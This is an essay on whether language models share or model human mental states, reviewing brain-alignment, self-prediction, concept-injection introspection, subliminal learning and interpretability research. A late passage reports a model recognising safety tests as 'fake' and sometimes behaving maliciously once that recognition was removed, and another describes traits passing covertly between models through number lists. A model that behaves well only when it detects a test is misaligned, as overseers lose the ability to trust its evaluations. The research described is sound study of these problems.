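This order appeared only in trained models, and it was stronger in larger models and with more context. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation was 0.44 for the smallest, which could have been chance, and 0.96 for the largest. For another model, it rose from 0.19 with no earlier words to 0.93 with a context of 1,000 words. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models follow a similar computational path. But the correlation mainly reflects the order of the steps. The layers are also stages in processing one word, whereas resonance with Anna concerns how her mood after one conversation leads to her mood the next day.

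Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing*, compared 16 models with EEG from 12 people reading English and 10 reading Chinese, measuring how far each state moved from one step to the next. The readers' brain activity changed continually, while the models changed little through most layers and then jumped near the end. This difference in pace doesn't contradict Raugel's result, because two systems can take the same steps in the same order at different speeds. The jump is also hard to interpret because Xiao and colleagues treat a model's layers as if they were moments in time, and the last layers have the special function of turning the model's state into a choice of next word.

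Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that models write longer chains of reasoning on problems that take people longer to solve, and saw this as a sign that people and models reason alike. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) reply, in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, that this assumes the correlation is causal. A problem with many steps could take both a person and a model longer even if they solved it in different ways.

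*Path to Intelligence* (2025) fits a rule that predicts brain activity from a model's states, and the predictions rise and fall with the real recordings. But the person and the model are responding to the same task, so shared input could explain the similarity. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) applies measures that neuroscientists use to tell wakefulness from unconsciousness to GPT-2 as it generates text. The measures distinguish structured reasoning from repetitive text, which the researchers liken to the difference between waking and unconscious brains. This analogy doesn't show that the states of the model and a brain change according to similar rules.

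No published study seems to have tested whether the states of a brain and a language model change according to the same rules as they process the same conversation. Dynamical Similarity Analysis could be a starting point for such a test, despite its known errors. Most existing experiments involve listening or reading, as *Linguistics and human brain* points out, though *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) models speaking and listening separately. To test resonance, researchers would have to record people's brain activity while they talk to the language model itself.

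One obvious difference is that Anna's mood can change overnight while nobody is talking to her, whereas an ordinary language model computes nothing between your messages. If you close the conversation on Monday and return on Friday, the model continues from the same text. A developer could add a clock or a background process, but the model would still need rules that make it change as Anna does.

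### Rapport with chatbots

Many people nevertheless feel that a chatbot understands them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA produced this feeling in some users mainly by turning their statements back into questions. Today's chatbots can produce it much more effectively. If you write that your sister's silence "felt like a door closing", a chatbot can match your tone and ask what was behind the door. Training chatbots to give answers people approve of can also favour replies that make people feel understood.

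None of this requires the chatbot to have a state like yours. There is some coupling between you, because the chatbot's state depends on what you write, but your feelings can affect it only through your words. If Anna types a cheerful message while crying, the chatbot receives only the cheerful message. It might guess from something she wrote earlier that she isn't cheerful, but it would be inferring that from her behaviour.

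Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, explains why human-sounding text is weak evidence of a mind. The viceroy butterfly has wings like those of the poisonous monarch because predators avoid that pattern. Once you know this, you can't infer from its wings that it is poisonous. Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to language models:

1. When people talk fluently about their thoughts and feelings, their words are normally good evidence that they are conscious.
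2. Developers train language models to produce text that resembles human text, so that readers will find it meaningful.
3. This training is the best explanation of why the text seems human.
4. So you can't infer from the text alone that the model is conscious.

The argument deliberately leaves open whether language models are conscious. A model may be conscious, just as a viceroy butterfly may be poisonous like the monarch it resembles, but showing either would take evidence beyond the resemblance. The argument applies less clearly to models that developers have trained to get things right as well as to sound human. Schwitzgebel thinks it still applies to current chatbots, because learning from human text remains the best explanation of why they sound human. It also applies to rapport, since a model can learn to write a comforting message from people who wrote such messages, whether or not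 it has any feeling to share.

You infer other people's feelings from outward signs too. You have never observed Anna's grief directly, so you rely on her face and words much as you rely on a chatbot's text. Schwitzgebel would say that the same sign can have different explanations. A child who learns the word for a new object also copies adults, but when she uses it correctly, the best explanation is that she knows what the object is. You also know that Anna has a brain and body like yours and that her husband has died. A better comparison for the chatbot is a salesman who has practised sounding sympathetic. His practice is a reason to doubt his sympathy, although you still have good reason to think he has feelings.

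The reply does show that rapport is weak evidence of understanding between people as well. The couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment greatly overestimated how well they knew each other's opinions. If you doubt that a chatbot understands you because rapport can mislead, that is also a reason for some doubt about your spouse. But you can usually assume that your spouse has roughly your kind of mind, and the brain comparisons give little support for assuming this about a chatbot.

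The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends a middle position in *AI Consciousness*. He expects millions of users to wrongly attribute human-like consciousness to AI friends and partners because of mimicry and role-play. He also thinks that AI systems might have a very alien form of consciousness, and that our theories are too immature to tell. He sees the illusion of talking to one lasting individual as part of the users' mistake. If he is right, there may be no continuing state for the user's own state to track. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* disputes this, arguing that a language model could be a lasting partner in conversation. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* points out that the illusion could harm users even if they didn't think the chatbot was conscious. For example, someone might organise her evenings around a companion she knows has no feelings.

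If a chatbot did have an alien form of consciousness, its human style could make that consciousness harder to understand. Unlike a bat, a chatbot uses human language. If it wrote to Anna about loss, it would use words that people have used for their own grief, and she would naturally imagine a state like hers. Her feeling of rapport might then mislead her about what the chatbot was experiencing.

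## Predicting a language model from inside and from outside

A chatbot's words might mislead Anna about its internal state, but researchers don't have to rely on them. They can copy a language model, retrain it or change its internal state mid-sentence, which nobody can do to Anna. They can also compare two predictors of a target model on the same task, one with the target's own machinery and one with only examples of its behaviour. If the first does better, the target seems to have privileged access, the ability to know something about itself that an observer of its behaviour could not know as well.

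### Models that predict their own answers

Most later studies respond to an experiment that Binder, Chua and colleagues reported in *Looking Inward* (2024). Suppose you give Llama the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and it continues with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, you ask what the second letter of its continuation would be. To answer "u", Llama needs information about its own behaviour, since another model might have written "Everest". Other questions were about whether its answer to a number puzzle would be even, or whether it would choose the option that made more money.

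The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 such questions, with correct answers taken from its own behaviour.
2. They trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of questions about Llama.
3. They asked both models to predict Llama on new material. After practising on Wikipedia sentences, for example, a model might face lists of animals. Neither model could write out any reasoning first.
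4. They repeated the test with the roles reversed.

| Target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't come from one model being better at the task. A lack of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

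The models also learned to predict the probabilities of their possible answers better, although their training examples showed only the most likely answer. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a question like this, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7. Training another model on Llama's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3.

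Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. The question contains the text the model would be answering, so the model can run its usual process on it, arrive at "Fuji" and pick out the "u". This is simulation with real inputs, which even Stich and Nichols accepted. GPT-4o can do the same, but it may arrive at "Everest". On this explanation, Llama doesn't have to observe its own states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel likewise argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the result is consistent with privileged access but doesn't show that the model monitors itself.

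### When the target changes

The researchers then took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts too, but it got no new training in predicting itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

This looks like the case that matters most, because bereavement changed Anna in a way that her past behaviour didn't reveal. But GPT-4o could predict its new answers because the predictor and the target were the same network, so retraining one retrained the other. An unaltered copy of GPT-4o would presumably have kept predicting the old answers, even though it was identical to the target until the change. You are at best like that copy, because even if your brain worked very much like Anna's until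 March, her loss didn't change yours as it changed hers.

The advantage also disappeared on some tasks. When the models had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Self-simulation would explain this, since a model may be able to work out one word internally but not a whole review.

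On another task, the models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5%. Perhaps the signs that a model will change its answer are mostly visible from outside. The benefits of training in self-prediction also did not extend consistently to broader tests of self-knowledge, or to tasks where a model has to coordinate with copies of itself.

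### Similar models and the same model

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised a different objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and that alone might explain why Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o does. A fair test needs a second model that is almost the same as the first.

They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives the sentences:

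direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure comes from asking the model which of two sentences is better English. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model.

A model's answers matched the probabilities of its close relatives about as well as its own. Only unrelated models matched significantly worse. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. In the grammar experiment, the match was weak for every pair of models, with correlations never above 0.25, so even a model's own answers were a poor guide to its probabilities.

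This counts against privileged access, but it weakly supports Bach's claim that a similar architecture helps. For understanding someone else, what matters is whether a similar mind predicts better than a dissimilar one, not whether a mind has a special advantage in predicting itself. Here the similar mind did predict slightly better. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Song and colleagues didn't train the models in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training.

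Later in 2025, some of the same researchers looked at temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) had asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a lightweight form of introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied with the example of a man who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on him while he slept, and correctly says that he has a fever. Anyone else could have learned this by reading the thermometer.

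Models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's. This shows that a correct self-report can come from reading one's own output. The result is weaker evidence against privileged access in general, because a model has no internal access to its temperature setting.

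More recent evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether explanations of a model's answer help other models predict what it will do next. The model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer. This advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering, so such reasoning may not explain it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple internal signals, but it didn't train a second model to predict the same reports, so it leaves privileged access undecided. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results so far mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still treats privileged access as a hypothesis.

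### Planting a concept

A model's report about itself is hard to check when nobody knows what its internal state means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published in 2025, that avoid this problem by putting a known concept into the state. For example, Lindsey recorded the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models when someone asked about bread, then subtracted their average activity for other words to get a pattern for bread. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its internal state and asked whether it noticed anything.

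Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't work out the answer by reading its own text. Without an injection, none of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text did no better than expected from their false alarms.

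Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model say yes, and found that they didn't produce more yeses to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But most trials failed. In one of the odder failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if the model had answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread". When asked about this, the model called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its internal state before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently judged what it had meant to say partly by its earlier internal state. After the injection, its account was causally connected to that state but still wrong, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

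### What the models noticed

Lederman and Mahowald have since repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026). Among responses that made sense, Qwen reported an injection up to 54% of the time and Llama up to 32%, depending on the layer. There were no false alarms in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong one, the answer was "apple" three times out of four, whatever the researchers had injected.

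Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. You might similarly notice an odd mood and blame the weather, when the real cause was a letter you read. The models were also suggestible. At one setting, an injection led Qwen to report in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the detection is real, because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than this.

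Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect injections in particular or anything unusual. In some trials they injected nothing, but added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported an injected thought in these trials. An instruction to be obsessed is arguably a kind of planted thought, and the models had no better answer available at first. When the researchers added an option for a manipulated prompt, the models still couldn't tell manipulated prompts from injections. Claude might do better, but outside researchers can't alter its internal state to find out.

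An injection that continues while the model answers might push it directly towards certain words. This explanation is less likely now that *Latent Introspection* (2026) has reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with an injection only during the first part of the conversation. Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a study in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms, although they hadn't been trained on those concepts. Such training might uncover an existing ability or teach the model a new trick for one kind of test.

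*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with an outside observer, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity. The model, OLMo 3 32B, was given nine short sentences, and the researchers disturbed its internal activity during one of them. The model then had to identify that sentence. On the same trials, the classifier picked a sentence based on the model's internal activity at the moment of answering.

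| Stage of the model's training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early, after 8.4 billion words or parts of words | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A random guess would be right 11.1% of the time. The classifier detected the disturbance long before the model could report it, and scored 37.2% even on an untrained network. The classifier had an advantage, since it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model was given none. When the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer of the finished model, the model's own accuracy fell to 37.7%. Still, the disturbance evidently left a trace that was easy to find. A model could report that trace without any general ability to inspect its own thinking, and someone with the right instrument could read it more accurately than the model did.

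### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which resembles resonance between models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the set-up. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a second model, the student, on the numbers the teacher produces. These contain no reference to cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and a small Qwen model, and another team found it in a small Gemma model.

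Cloud and colleagues reported that traits pass mainly between models with the same starting point. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose teacher and student began with the same weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and the teacher then acquired its trait through a small change *d*. For any input, let *J* describe how the output shifts when the weights shift. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

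η *J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η is a small positive number. To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by *d*:

*d*ᵀ(η *J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η ‖*Jd*‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. With different starting weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer *Jd*, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only small changes to the weights, so it doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that has only been instructed to love cats. It also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the part of *d* responsible for cats.

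The explanation may be incomplete. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of training a model with less compute by adjusting a small number of added weights. If that is right, the transfer depends on how the student is trained as well as on its initial weights.

Subliminal learning fits the definition of resonance well. Through contact with the teacher's output, the student comes to behave like the teacher, and the effect is strongest when the two are built alike. One difference is that an evening with Anna changes your present condition, *x*, while training changes the student's rules, *f*. The student therefore still shows a preference for cats in later conversations unrelated to the teacher or its numbers.

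But a model can acquire a trait without understanding it. The student's answers show its own preference for cats, and nothing suggests that it can tell the teacher shares that preference. Similarly, you can pick up Ben's accent over a summer without knowing where he comes from. If asked to guess the teacher's favourite animal, the student might answer "cat" by assuming that the teacher is like itself. The prediction would be correct, but the student couldn't trace the teacher's preference to the instruction that caused it.

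However, someone else could learn from the transfer. A researcher who found the list of numbers could train a copy of the starting model on it and ask the copy about animals. Because the copy shares the teacher's machinery, its answers might reveal the teacher's love of cats, which she could never have seen by reading the numbers. She could discover this preference without sharing it.

### Machines that model others by reusing themselves

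Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, built a system that uses an agent's own workings to understand another agent, as Goldman thought people do. They wanted it to work out at the same time which things around it are agents and what those agents are trying to do.

They trained one simple agent to collect food on a grid of 15 by 15 squares, and another to reach the lower-left edge. The empathy system started as a copy of the food collector, and a penalty discouraged it from changing too much. It then watched the edge-seeker, without being told what the edge-seeker wanted or which move it was making. A decoy that wandered at random was on the grid too. The system predicted what would happen next by supposing that an agent rather like itself was choosing the moves:

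P(next state) = sum over actions of P(action) × P(next state, given the present state and that action)

To predict well, the system had to keep its model of how moves change the grid roughly intact while revising its model of which squares an agent would try to reach. The decoy's moves had no goal. The researchers then let the system play the edge game itself. After about 35 rounds, it did far better than a random walker and almost as well as the agent it had watched.

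The system therefore learned a goal that it had never had, which a simple copy of itself would have got wrong. But the researchers compared it only with the random walker and the edge-seeker, and not with a second system that started from random weights, so it is hard to say how much the food collector's experience helped. Both agents also had the same design and ran on the same small grid. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens as the two agents become less alike, which you would need to know before using the method on an alien mind.

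The method is closer to simulation than to resonance, because the system models the edge-seeker's goal without adopting it. The researchers eventually want to combine the two agents' goals into a joint policy, so that the system would act partly on the other agent's behalf. This would resemble the belief resonance in Pöppel and colleagues' simulated kitchens and, as in the kitchens, would come after the system had inferred the other agent's goal.

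Self-other overlap training, which Carauleanu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is closer to sharing a state. It trains a language model so that its internal representations of itself and of others become more alike. Kuhn and colleagues say that this can produce behaviour that looks well aligned with human goals, but object that it rests mainly on intuition and requires researchers to identify the right representations first. The training may make a model kinder to others, but it could also make the model worse at predicting them, because prediction requires keeping track of how they differ from it. A model that no longer distinguishes its own information from Vicki's will predict that she looks for her violin in the red container.

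### Reading states without entering them

Interpretability researchers try to learn what a network's internal states mean and do, without sharing those states or relying on the model's reports. Rubin's classifier is a very simple example, since it learned to detect only one fact. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a much more general method called the Jacobian lens.

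Let *h* be the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at a given word and layer. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to *h* would affect the model's final state, both at that word and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 passages to get a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. The lens then gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

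Here *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final state into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The top words are those the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many passages separates this general tendency from the state's effect in any one sentence.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" as it counted. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function. In safety tests, the lens also showed words for emotional reactions, such as "panic", that the model didn't express in its text.

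Gurnee and colleagues then changed these states to see whether they mattered. When they suppressed the states that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, the model can also use the same state for many purposes. Once "France" is active, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

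In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these states, the model sometimes behaved maliciously. Someone who had watched only its behaviour in tests would have expected it to behave just as well outside them. Reading the model's internal states gave the researchers warning of a distribution shift before it happened, without their having to share those states. But removing the states also creates an unfamiliar case, so the altered model may not behave exactly as the intact one would in a real situation.

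The researchers also made a prediction that would have been hard to reach from behaviour alone. If a model reasons with the same states it uses for what it might say, training it to say different things should change how it acts, even when it isn't saying them. To test this, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the states that this training had added undid most of the improvement.

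Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. The basic lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single unit, usually a word or part of a word. It shows mostly noise in the first third of the network, and it misses most of what the model represents. It also labels a state by the words that the state makes more likely, so it can't label a state that never makes any word more likely.

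The labels need interpretation too. A researcher who reads "panic" knows what panic leads to in people, but Benson-Tilsen's argument about gemini modelling suggests that a similar state might have different effects in a mind built differently. Researchers can check this by strengthening or removing the state and watching what happens. This test can't show whether the model feels anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.
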